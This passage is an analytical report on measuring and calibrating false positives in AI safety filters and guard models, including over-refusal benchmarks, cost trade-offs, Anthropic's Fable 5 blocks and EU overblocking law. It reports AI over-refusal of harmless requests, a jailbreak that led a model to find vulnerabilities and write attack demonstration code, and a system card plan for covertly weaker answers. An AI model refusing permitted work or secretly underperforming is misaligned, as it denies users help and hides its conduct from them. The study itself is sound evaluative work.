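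OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts by using software to rewrite harmful requests as safe ones that resembled them. It found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). These two benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Developers may have trained newer models on the published prompts, in which case a low refusal rate shows only that a model has learnt those prompts.

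In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended XSTest to 12 types of prompt, with harmless examples such as a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Each type has only 25 or 35 harmless prompts, so one more refusal raises the rate for that type by three or four percentage points. They judged the answers by hand and counted partial refusals separately. DeepSeek-Coder refused 12.8% of the harmless prompts outright and another 8.3% in part, so its over-refusal rate is 13% or 21%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

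The paper also gives two refusal rates for one model, Qwen2-VL, which is a reason for caution about published rates. The rate is 57.2% in the text but 27.4% in the table. The rows for the 12 types average 27.4%, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

*Health-ORSC-Bench* applies OR-Bench's method to health. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,306 harmful requests and had a language model with few safety restrictions turn them into 39,886 harmless ones. Seven guard models then voted on each prompt, and the 31,920 that at least four of them labelled harmless became the benchmark. The benchmark is unsuitable for measuring the false positive rates of guard models because the vote removes any harmless question that most of them wrongly flag.

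The most quoted results come from a subset of 1,000 "Hard" prompts, each refused by at least ten of the 30 tested models. This selection guaranteed an average refusal rate of at least about 33%, however rarely the models refuse ordinary questions. The actual average was 42%, and individual models ranged from 0.1% for Qwen-Max to 81.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. The differences between models are informative, but the average mostly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts.

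Even within this subset, a model's average refusal rate can differ from its rate on a particular subject. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50% of the prompts overall but 83% of the 121 about biological or chemical harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused 47% overall but 21% of those 121.

OverBench selects even more directly for prompts that models refuse. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of each of 25 models and identified the words that most influenced its predictions. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless prompts containing those words, and kept the prompts that the classifier expected the model to refuse. The resulting dataset has 450,000 prompts. At least five of the 25 models had refused each of the 30,000 prompts in the hard subset, so the average refusal rate on that subset must be at least 20%.

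This method is good for finding faults, and its prompts can be updated for new models, but it gives a poor estimate of how often users meet those faults. If one real health question in 1,000 resembles the benchmark, and a model refuses half of those but no others, its over-refusal rate is 50% on the benchmark and 0.05% on real health questions.

Sampling ordinary conversations introduces the opposite bias. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew its harmless prompts at random from WildChat conversations that the dataset's makers had labelled safe. Such a sample is closer to everyday use but contains few examples of rare genres, so a filter can do well on it and still wrongly flag most laboratory protocols.

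### POLY-GUARD

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of guard models by subject, tested 19 models in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. It extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and used language models to write over 100,000 items that broke or obeyed them. Performance varied widely by domain. Granite Guardian 3B had an F₁ score of 90% in finance but only 64% in code.

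To make the benign social media posts, a language model changed as few words as possible in a harmful post to give it a clearly safe purpose, such as education or satire. For the benign legal requests, o4-mini was told to be realistic and detailed, and wrote five from scratch for each of 200 rules. It also wrote five malicious requests per rule, which were then rephrased to sound beneficial to society. The legal rules came from seven documents, mostly guidance from American bar associations, and covered misuse such as forged evidence and fraudulent filings.

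The table pools the results for all seven documents, so every request counts equally.

| Guard model | Malicious legal requests flagged | Benign legal requests flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 | 86.6% | 91.1% | −0.05 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 48.2% | 71.3% | −0.23 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 66.2% | 67.6% | −0.01 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 74.6% | 12.4% | 0.62 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 33.6% | 8.1% | 0.26 |
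| WildGuard | 65.3% | 2.8% | 0.63 |
| LLM Guard (uses GPT-4o) | 58.8% | 0.1% | 0.59 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.5% | 0% | 0.01 |

None of the three LlamaGuard models did better than chance, and LlamaGuard 3 did considerably worse. The rephrasing may be partly responsible, since it gave only the malicious requests a friendly tone. Meta's standard policy for the later versions also has a category for specialized legal, financial and medical advice. The original LlamaGuard, which lacked that category, flagged only one of the 1,000 benign requests. Many of the later versions' false positives may therefore have occurred because the model followed Meta's policy while the benchmark applied a different one.

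Azure Content Safety never flagged a benign request but caught only five of the 1,000 malicious ones. Kang and colleagues give its recall as 0.3% rather than 0.5% because they weight the seven documents equally, regardless of size. Four other models also had no false positives in law, and none caught more than 2% of the malicious requests. As with the small version of Prompt Guard 2 on contracts, a false positive rate of zero means little without the recall.

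Filters with similar F₁ scores can have very different false positive rates. In law, LlamaGuard 2 scored 62.2% and MDJudge 2 scored 65.6%, but LlamaGuard 2 flagged 91% of the benign requests and MDJudge 2 flagged 1%. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7%, higher than either.

The results also depend on how much of a conversation the guard model sees. For requests based on the American Bar Association's guidance, including the chatbot's answer raised Aegis Defensive's false positive rate from 1% to 54%. It lowered Granite Guardian 3B's from 14% to zero, but also cut that model's recall from 70% to 3%.

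Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models often lean towards missing harm to avoid false alarms. This fits most of the models in the legal test, though not the later LlamaGuards. On social media, the models averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall, but the precision looks high partly because half of the test items were harmful. A filter with those averages would flag about 20% of benign posts, and if only 1% of posts were harmful, its precision would be about 2%.

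The legal test has 1,000 benign requests, but the detailed results divide them among 75 risk categories. A category based on a single rule has only five requests. In one such category, Granite Guardian 3B flagged three of the five, a false positive rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%.

### Who decides what is harmless

A false positive rate is only as reliable as the labels on the test items. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two AI agents argue over whether an answer breaks a written policy and a third gives the verdict. Among the cases where the system disagreed with a dataset's labels, the researchers found several harmful answers that the dataset had labelled safe, including one that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes.

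A filter that correctly flags such an answer gets a false positive on its record. If a fraction *e* of the "harmless" items are really harmful, a filter with recall *r* and a true false positive rate *f* will appear to have a rate of

(1 − *e*)*f* + *er*.

If 2% of the texts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would have a measured false positive rate of 1.9%. Nearly all of the apparent false positives would be harmful texts that were mislabelled.

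Suleymanov and colleagues report examples of labels they consider wrong, which don't show how common such errors are. Each label they overturn also makes their own system look better. Some of the examples are debatable. In one, a chatbot offers to write fake news, but the quoted passage contains none. Even when three people labelled answers under a single written policy, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect.

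Language models are cheaper than human labellers, but using them can hide the errors that matter most. In *TRACE*, three models vote on whether each item is safe. If all three make the same mistake as a filter that treats any protocol naming a toxin as dangerous, they will label a harmless protocol unsafe, and the filter's false alarm will count as a correct detection.

A test of a chatbot also needs a way to decide whether each answer is a refusal. For OverBench, Pu and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the remaining answers. A manual check of 500 answers found that this method had 94% precision and 91% recall, which is good enough when refusals are common but not when they are rare. If half of those 500 answers were refusals, the method mislabelled about 6% of the ordinary answers as refusals. At that rate, a model that refuses 1% of harmless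 prompts would appear to refuse nearly 7%.

### People who don't appeal

Operators that cannot label everything sometimes treat successful disputes as a measure of their mistakes. On YouTube, uploaders win about one dispute for every 290 Content ID claims. If every uploader with a wrong claim disputed it and won, about 0.3% of claims would be wrong. If only one in ten did so, the figure would be 3.4%, and if only one in 100 did, it would be 34%. We cannot determine which figure is right from the number of disputes alone.

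People with more at stake are more likely to appeal. Others may not appeal because they fear a penalty or assume the software is right. A falling dispute rate can therefore mean that the filter has improved or that users have given up appealing.

Even a perfect count of wrong claims would not give a false positive rate, which also requires the number of harmless uploads that received no claim. Chatbot users often have no formal way to dispute a refusal. They rephrase the question, try another product or do the work themselves, and the operator may not record any of this as a complaint.

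### The rule of three

Suppose a filter raises no false alarms in a test on *n* harmless items. If its true false positive rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a filter raises no false alarms in *n* harmless items, we can say with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items without a single false alarm. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 items. For a report on five genres, the tester needs 3,000 items from each, because 15,000 items of mixed text would show only that the average rate is low.

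Few of the tests described so far are large enough to establish a very low error rate. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the 1,193 contracts in the test by Heimann and colleagues, which puts its rate of flagging such contracts below about 0.25%. *RefusalBench* has only 47 benign prompts, so even a model that answered all of them could have a true refusal rate of 6%. Asking each prompt five times doesn't help much, because the five answers are likely to agree.

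Similar requests carry less information than independent ones. If a filter's results on the five requests for each *POLY-GUARD* rule had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 benign legal requests would carry only as much information as about 333 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Azure Content Safety flagged none of the 1,000, which would then put its false positive rate below 0.9% instead of 0.3%. Both limits apply only to requests like those o4-mini wrote, and real clients may write very different ones.

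The rule also makes accurate labels more important. If one of the 3,000 items is harmful but labeled harmless, the filter could correctly flag it and still seem to fail, so testers need to recheck every flagged item before counting it as a false positive.

### Which genres have a measured rate

The best figure from everyday use is for code. In GitHub's 2021 trial of Copilot, the false positive rate was about 0.09%, though that filter is now old. For the cybersecurity classifiers that interrupt programmers now, published sources give complaints and percentage reductions but no false positive rate on ordinary defensive code.

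The measured error rates in law cover prompt-injection detectors on real contracts, guard models on synthetic requests, and refusals on disturbing court documents. The only evidence on blocked licences is users' reports and one small test.

*RefusalBench* reports refusal rates for protein design prompts written for the test. Nobody has published a refusal rate for a representative sample of harmless laboratory protocols, or the rate at which DNA screening flags ordinary orders.

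Scripture and liturgy have no measured error rate, only individual reports and a few striking examples. Traditional music has no measured rate either. The closest evidence is the Content ID audit, but its free recordings were all classical.

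## How many false alarms should a filter accept?

Whether a filter raises too many false alarms depends not only on its false positive rate but also on how much harm its false alarms and misses do. A rate of 5% could be well worth accepting in a filter that helps prevent a pandemic, but far too high in one that withholds software licences.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*, given everything the filter knows about it. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss. If the operator blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because blocking is a mistake only if the request was harmless. If the operator lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to

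*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (never block) |
| 1/19 | 95% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

In the earlier example, a filter that blocks every request naming a dangerous pathogen stops about 200 honest users for each attacker, so only about 0.5% of the requests it flags are harmful. Even with such low precision, the filter is worth running if a miss does more than 200 times as much harm as a false alarm.

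Blocking a whole subject is much harder to justify. If one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, blocking all of them makes sense only if answering the harmful one is at least 99,999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

A ratio that large is possible when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. If a false alarm costs an honest user $5 in lost time, and one missed request in a million leads to a $100 billion disaster, the average miss costs $100,000 and the cut-off is about 0.005%. But nobody knows the one-in-a-million figure to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size moves the cut-off by the same factor.

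At the other extreme, letting Claude print the GPL harms no one, so C_FN is zero, the cut-off is 100%, and no match is strong enough to justify a block. A filter for bioweapons and a filter for licences should therefore have different tolerances for false alarms, even if the same company runs both.

The harm from a missed attack and the harm from a false alarm both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Blocking an attacker prevents little harm if they can get the same help elsewhere, and blocking an honest user does little harm if another model answers just as well. Most of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 is about these two comparisons.

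### Anthropic's case for broad blocking

Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic and that the model could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. It adds that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a filter that stopped only obvious requests would miss the most dangerous people.

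The assessment is evidence that such attackers exist. It doesn't show how often they use commercial chatbots or how much a chatbot would speed them up, and we need both to apply the cost rule. Anthropic's own capability tests are relevant to the second question, but outsiders can't inspect most of them.

Broad blocking also gives some protection against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the boundary. If the boundary is set well within harmless requests, that user reaches answers that were probably safe anyway. Some false alarms therefore have a benefit that the cost rule leaves out when it treats each request separately.

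The jailbreak that led to Fable's withdrawal in June is a good test of this argument. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a classifier to block the technique, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

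By Anthropic's account, the new block prevented almost no harm and made false alarms more common. The block would fail the cost rule if C_FN included only the damage from cyberattacks. But the jailbreak had prompted export controls that took Fable away from every user for more than two weeks, and Anthropic had good reason to avoid a repeat. An operator also counts its own legal and political losses in C_FN, so it may accept more false alarms than the danger to the public would justify.

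Anthropic also argues that releasing Fable with a crude biology filter, rather than waiting for a better one, helped programmers and writers and left biologists no worse off, since they would otherwise have had no Fable in the meantime.

That reasoning is sound for a temporary block. It is weaker once the better filter exists, which took about two months, and it doesn't explain why drug designers still lacked access after the August update. Only the danger of misuse could justify those later blocks. The argument also depends on delay being the only alternative, but Anthropic could perhaps have opened a scheme for vetted biologists on launch day.

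### The critics' case

The most detailed attack is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post that an anonymous biologist wrote while Fable was offline. The biologist argues that all technologies have good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology must show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad, and a vivid scenario is not enough to show this. Fable's original safeguards, if applied to every new model, would have blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

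The biologist also doubts Anthropic's competence to measure the danger. Anthropic's tests of biological risk are mostly secret, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a benchmark Anthropic released to measure skill in analysing biological data. One question is about which human organ a dataset came from, but the dataset contains mouse genes. The biologist admits checking the questions only briefly, and errors in this benchmark are weak evidence about the quality of the risk tests. But because those tests are mostly secret, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word for the size of C_FN.

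The post also argues that biology advances through slow experiments, which even superhuman reasoning can't skip. If so, a model gives an attacker less help than Anthropic fears. It also gives an honest scientist less help, so blocking the scientist does less harm. Both sides of the ratio shrink, and the cut-off may stay where it was. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the post's closing claim that these models could save millions of lives.

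*RefusalBench* shows that some models refuse ordinary protein design, and a refusal can stop an automated workflow. But nobody has measured how much research the blocks have prevented or delayed, or how long the delays lasted.

The availability of rival models is a stronger objection. The biologist claims that, because of Chinese models, restrictions would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. If 90% of the attackers Fable turns away can get equivalent help from a less guarded model, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm it otherwise would. The ratio of harm from a missed attack to harm from a false alarm then falls from 999 to about 100, and the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 1%. Honest users who switch also end up with a provider that may check for misuse less carefully.

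How far this applies depends on how good the alternatives are at the dangerous tasks, not on how rarely they refuse. Mistral Large 3 answered nearly everything in *RefusalBench*, but that doesn't make it as useful to an attacker as Fable. A delay of several months may also be worthwhile if governments and laboratories use the time to prepare. Still, each block becomes harder to justify as unguarded models catch up, so an operator should review its blocks as well as its classifiers.

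The damage to trust is the best documented of these harms, though it came mainly from a different safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a system card passage in which Anthropic said the model would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert limits "appalling", and former White House adviser Dean Ball said they strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible.

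The reaction was out of proportion to the 0.03% because users couldn't tell which answers were affected. Anyone working on AI who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Telling users about every block also helps attackers, who can map the filter's boundary by trial and error. Anthropic said it had hidden the limits partly because a hidden filter can be narrower, and it warned that users might see more false positives after it stopped hiding them. Visible limits are probably still better for honest users, who can at least rephrase a request or go elsewhere when they know that a filter has acted.

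### How much a fallback helps

Anthropic's defence of broad blocking relies heavily on fallback to Opus. An honest user who gets Opus's answer instead of Fable's loses only the difference between the two, plus any time spent dealing with the switch.

If an outright refusal does 10 units of harm to an honest user and a miss does 9,990, the cut-off for refusing is a 0.1% chance that the request is harmful. The effect of falling back to a weaker model instead depends on whom that model can help.

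| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Fallback that recovers 80% of the value for honest users only | 2 | 9,990 | 0.02% |
| Fallback that recovers 80% for honest users and attackers | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |

In the second row, the operator can justify a broader filter because each mistake does less harm. But if the broader filter makes five times as many mistakes, honest users as a group are no better off. In the third row, the weaker model is nearly as useful to attackers as the stronger one, so fallback is no reason to broaden the filter.

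School biology probably fits the second row, since Opus can explain photosynthesis well but can't design a virus as well as Fable can. Professional drug design doesn't fit that row because the chemist needs the very skill that Anthropic withholds, so the fallback recovers much less of the value.

Fallback also does not always work. Developers who call Fable from their own software have to switch it on. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that the setting applies to one request at a time, so developers can easily leave it out of requests from a retry button or a secondary agent. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the refusal stands.

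Filters can also hinder independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused their prompts or passed them to Opus, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. Outside evaluation is one of the few checks on a company's claims about its own model, so losing it also harms people who never sent a blocked request.

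### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable launched, Anthropic did not charge for biology requests blocked before any output. By September 2026 it charged for those and for similarly blocked requests to develop competing AI models or extract the model's private reasoning. If another model then answers, the customer also pays for that answer, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of moving the conversation. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's servers can send requests straight to the fallback model, which avoids a new charge for a blocked request at every turn.

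The charge does fall heavily on anyone who probes the filters in bulk. An attacker who sends 10,000 variations of a prompt pays 10,000 times, while an honest user may pay once. But the charge depends on the length of the input, so a researcher who uploads papers totalling 200,000 tokens pays as much for one block as an attacker pays for 400 prompts of 500 tokens each.

Anthropic explains its choice of these categories in two ways. The developers' guide says they have "low volumes of false positives", while the help page says they have the lowest false positive rates. These are different claims, because a category with little traffic can have few false positives but a high false positive rate.

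Even a filter with a low false positive rate can block mostly harmless requests. If 10 of 100,000 biology requests are harmful, and the filter catches them all with a false positive rate of 0.5%, it blocks 10 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked requests come from honest users. The filter also affects scientists whose dual-use work Anthropic blocks on purpose.

An operator that charges for requests it blocks by mistake has less incentive to reduce those mistakes than one that refunds the charge and bears the computing expense itself. Anthropic could keep the deterrent and remove much of the unfairness by charging for blocked requests only after an account has reached a certain number of blocks.

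### European law on overblocking

Copyright law sets some limits on false alarms, at least for platforms that host uploads. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform such as YouTube is liable for infringing uploads unless it makes best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the filtering duties, arguing that they would lead platforms to block lawful speech.

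In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU upheld Article 17 but restricted how platforms may comply with it. IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court accepted that no valid alternative to automatic filters seemed to exist. But the court's press release states that the directive excludes measures that "filter and block lawful content when uploading".

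In paragraph 86 of the judgment, reprinted in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022), the judges explain that matching is insufficient because a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. They add that copyright exceptions differ between member states, some works are in the public domain, and some authors post their work for free. Old hymns and traditional tunes are examples of public-domain works.

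The judges set no maximum error rate. In *What happens next with upload filters in the EU*, the digital rights network EDRi reads the ruling as allowing filters only against clearly infringing uploads, and notes that the legal scholar Martin Husovec doubts whether anyone can build such a filter. If "clearly" meant a probability of 95%, one wrongful block would count as much as 19 misses under the cost rule. Anthropic's biology filter is based on the opposite judgment, that a miss is worse than a wrongful block.

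The ruling is about blocking, and most Content ID claims don't block the video. If they did, the 45% of free classical recordings that Content ID claimed in the audit would seem hard to reconcile with this standard. Article 17 doesn't cover a chatbot that declines to write out a licence, since the chatbot isn't hosting a user's upload.

Germany's law on upload platforms, in force since August 2021, applies the principle through numerical limits. It creates a class of uses "presumed to be lawful", which a platform must leave online until it has decided any complaint. According to the government's bill, published by the Bundestag, the purpose is to avoid disproportionate blocking by automated systems. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of the other person's work and combine it with other material. The use must also be minor, or the user must mark it as legally permitted. The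 European Audiovisual Observatory lists the limits for minor uses as 15 seconds of film or sound and 160 characters of text.

The law professor Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider explained to parliament that these limits create only a temporary presumption that short copying is legal, which a rights holder can rebut. While the parties argue, the rights holder has to wait if the copying is below the limit, but the uploader may have to wait if it is above.

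Germany's text limit is higher than those of some filters. The 12-word opening of "Amazing Grace" has 63 characters, which is over Microsoft's limit for lyrics but well within Germany's. Formulaic genres benefit less, because people usually need the whole text or tune. At 110 beats a minute, with two beats to the bar, one eight-bar part of a reel lasts about nine seconds. Players normally repeat the part, so the excerpt runs past 15 seconds, and a complete performance includes the whole tune.

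Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, raised this problem before the law passed, warning that private recordings of public-domain classical music could still be blocked automatically because software could mistake them for complete copies of protected recordings. Reda also objected that the government had cut the text limit from 1,000 characters to 160. Brieske and Peukert (2022) examined the law's impact on several platforms in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, a title that suggests doubt about whether the law changed much.

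### Chance resemblance in court

Two cases in Munich have considered whether an AI model's output could match a protected work by accident. In one, decided in November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

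Complexity is close to what surprisal measures, so the reasoning is better than a plain count of matching words. The case was also easy, since both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction* reports that even a 15-word passage infringed. That length should not become a general limit, because the 14-word governing-law clause discussed earlier is almost as long and one drafter in 46 might write it independently.

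The second case is more relevant to traditional music. GEMA won it against the music generator Suno in July 2026, when the court found that Suno's models had memorized six pop songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". For one of the six, the order by the Munich Regional Court I (2026) covers only the refrain. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, the title and a style but no melody, and that the judges considered the resemblance too long and complex to be random.

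In *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today*, forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) disputes the inference, arguing that similarity proves memorization only if the common vocabulary of pop music can't explain it. GEMA reportedly needed 124 attempts for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and it might have refined its instructions until the tune emerged. McBrearty nevertheless found the results closer to the originals than shared style "comfortably explains", and noted that a long series of stock gestures can't be considered stock when it appears in the same order.

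Morrison Foerster later reported that GEMA repeated identical prompts, which answers part of this objection. With 176 independent attempts, the chance of at least one accidental match is at most 176 times the chance for a single attempt, so repetition removes about 7.5 bits of evidence. In the earlier example of a 12-note melody, a match worth 36 bits would still occur by chance in only about 1 in 390 million such sets of attempts. A match worth 12 bits, as in a style with only two plausible choices per note, would occur by chance in about 4% of them.

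Repetition therefore matters a good deal for a short, conventional tune but little for a long, distinctive song. The prompts also included the lyrics, which fix the number of syllables and much of the stress, so a proper baseline would be the melodies that musicians write for the same words without knowing the song. PPC Land reports that the judges did their own musicological analysis.

Neither judgment is final, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) confirms that the OpenAI ruling is under appeal. But both make a miss more expensive for AI companies. Suno faces penalties of up to €250,000 per breach, while a company that wrongly withholds a folk tune or a licence risks little more than annoying a customer. A company that applies the cost rule using its own costs will therefore block too much, even if its filter estimates every probability correctly.

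Like Company v Google, a case pending before the CJEU, could produce a test for the whole EU. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, regards it as a potential landmark. Digital Policy Alert reports that on 3 November 2026 the court's Advocate General found that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses their articles. The opinion, which does not bind the judges, concerns text fetched from a known source, so it may leave open how courts should treat a match that could be due to genre conventions.

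## How can a filter be calibrated for one genre?

To calibrate a filter for one genre, an operator sets its threshold using harmless examples of that genre instead of general traffic. The operator first uses the cost rule to help choose a false alarm budget, which is the largest share of harmless texts the filter may flag. Setting the threshold is then mostly a matter of counting how many of the examples the filter would flag at each possible threshold.

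### Setting the threshold

Suppose a company wants its filter to flag no more than 1% of harmless contracts. It can proceed as follows:

1. Collect harmless contracts like those that customers will submit, and have someone confirm that they are harmless.
2. Divide them at random into a calibration set and a held-out set.
3. Freeze the filter, including its instructions, and score the calibration set.
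4. Set the threshold at the quantile that meets the budget. With 1,999 calibration contracts and a budget of 1%, this is the 20th-highest score, and the filter acts only on scores above it.
5. Run the filter on the held-out set. If it flags far more than 1%, look for a difference between the two sets or an error in the software.
6. Measure recall again on harmful texts in the same genre, because moving the threshold has changed it.
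7. Start again with fresh examples whenever the model or its instructions change, or when customers begin sending a different kind of contract.

Step 4 can also be written as a formula. For a new text with score *s* and *n* calibration examples (also called reference examples),

p(*s*) = (1 + number of reference scores at or above *s*) / (*n* + 1).

The filter acts if p(*s*) is no larger than the budget. If 19 of the 1,999 contracts score at least as high as the new one, p is 20/2,000, or exactly 1%, and the filter flags it. If 20 do, p is 1.05% and the contract passes.

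A p of 1% means about 1% of harmless contracts score this high or higher. It doesn't mean the contract has a 99% chance of being harmful, because that chance also depends on how common harmful contracts are and how they score.

The formula uses only the order of the scores, so it works even when the scores estimate probability poorly, as guard models' scores tend to. *Safety Reconstructed* compared the probabilities that 13 guard models assigned with how often the texts were harmful. The average gap ranged from about 9 to 26 percentage points, so an operator can't safely put these scores straight into the cost rule.

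### What the formula guarantees

If a new harmless contract comes from the same mix as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any rank when all 2,000 contracts, including the new one, are ordered by score. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore 20/2,000, or 1%, whatever the scoring method. The formula counts ties against flagging the new contract, so they can only reduce false alarms.

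With *n* calibration examples, p is never lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a budget of 1% requires at least 99 examples and a budget of 0.1% at least 999. With fewer, the filter would never flag anything.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that an operator has only one set, which may give a higher false positive rate than the average. With 1,999 examples, the true rate will be above 1% about 47% of the time and above 1.5% about 2% of the time. A company that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the rate at or below 1% can use the 13th-highest score instead of the 20th, and accept lower recall. Bates and colleagues also derive a stricter version of p that holds at every threshold at once.

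A more serious problem arises when new texts differ from the calibration examples. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a phishing filter on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on another. With a budget of 1%, the filter flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails. In general, if the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new harmless texts is ε, the false positive rate can rise to the budget plus ε.

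The false positive rate can also exceed the budget because of how a company collects its examples. If it uses only texts that the previous filter let through, the set will lack the harmless texts with the highest scores, and the new threshold will be too low. An attacker who can slip texts into the calibration set can also move the threshold.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the false-positive rate across the whole mix of documents. In a set of 1,900 leases and 99 merger agreements, a filter could stay within a 1% false-positive limit while flagging a fifth of the merger agreements. A company that handles both should calibrate the filter separately for each.

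### What a threshold can't fix

The formula controls the false alarm rate but does not guarantee any level of recall. Bista and colleagues compared thresholds calibrated with it to thresholds tuned in the ordinary way on a separate validation set, all with a target false alarm rate of 1%.

| Model | Distinct scores | False positive rate, ordinary → calibrated | Recall, ordinary → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
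| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave round scores such as 0.9 and 0.95, so their thresholds could move only in large jumps. GPT-4o's next threshold within the false positive limit missed nearly half of the phishing and spam. Averaging the scores from three GPT-4o runs with some randomness produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Both models are old, but anyone who asks a current model for a danger rating out of ten will have the same problem.

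Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 harmless examples, and would reject a model if the budget leaves it with too little recall. This may happen often in formulaic genres. In the earlier invented example, scores averaged 20 for everyday requests, 70 for harmless laboratory protocols and 80 for harmful requests, each with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose protocols make up 2% of harmless traffic.

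| 1% budget applied to | Threshold | Harmless protocols flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless traffic | 70 | 50% | 84% |
| Harmless protocols only | 93 | 1% | 9% |

If an operator calibrates the filter on all traffic, all the false positives it allows fall on protocols. Calibrating on protocols alone protects scientists from these errors, but the filter then stops hardly anyone. Neither threshold is acceptable, so the operator needs a score that better separates legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic achieved this by retraining Fable 5's biology classifier in its August update, and *ChemGuard-MS* does so by using two questions instead of one.

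### ChemGuard-MS

Language models can now operate chemical software and laboratory equipment. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that allows or blocks these operations. It assesses the compound and the requested action separately, then combines the two results.

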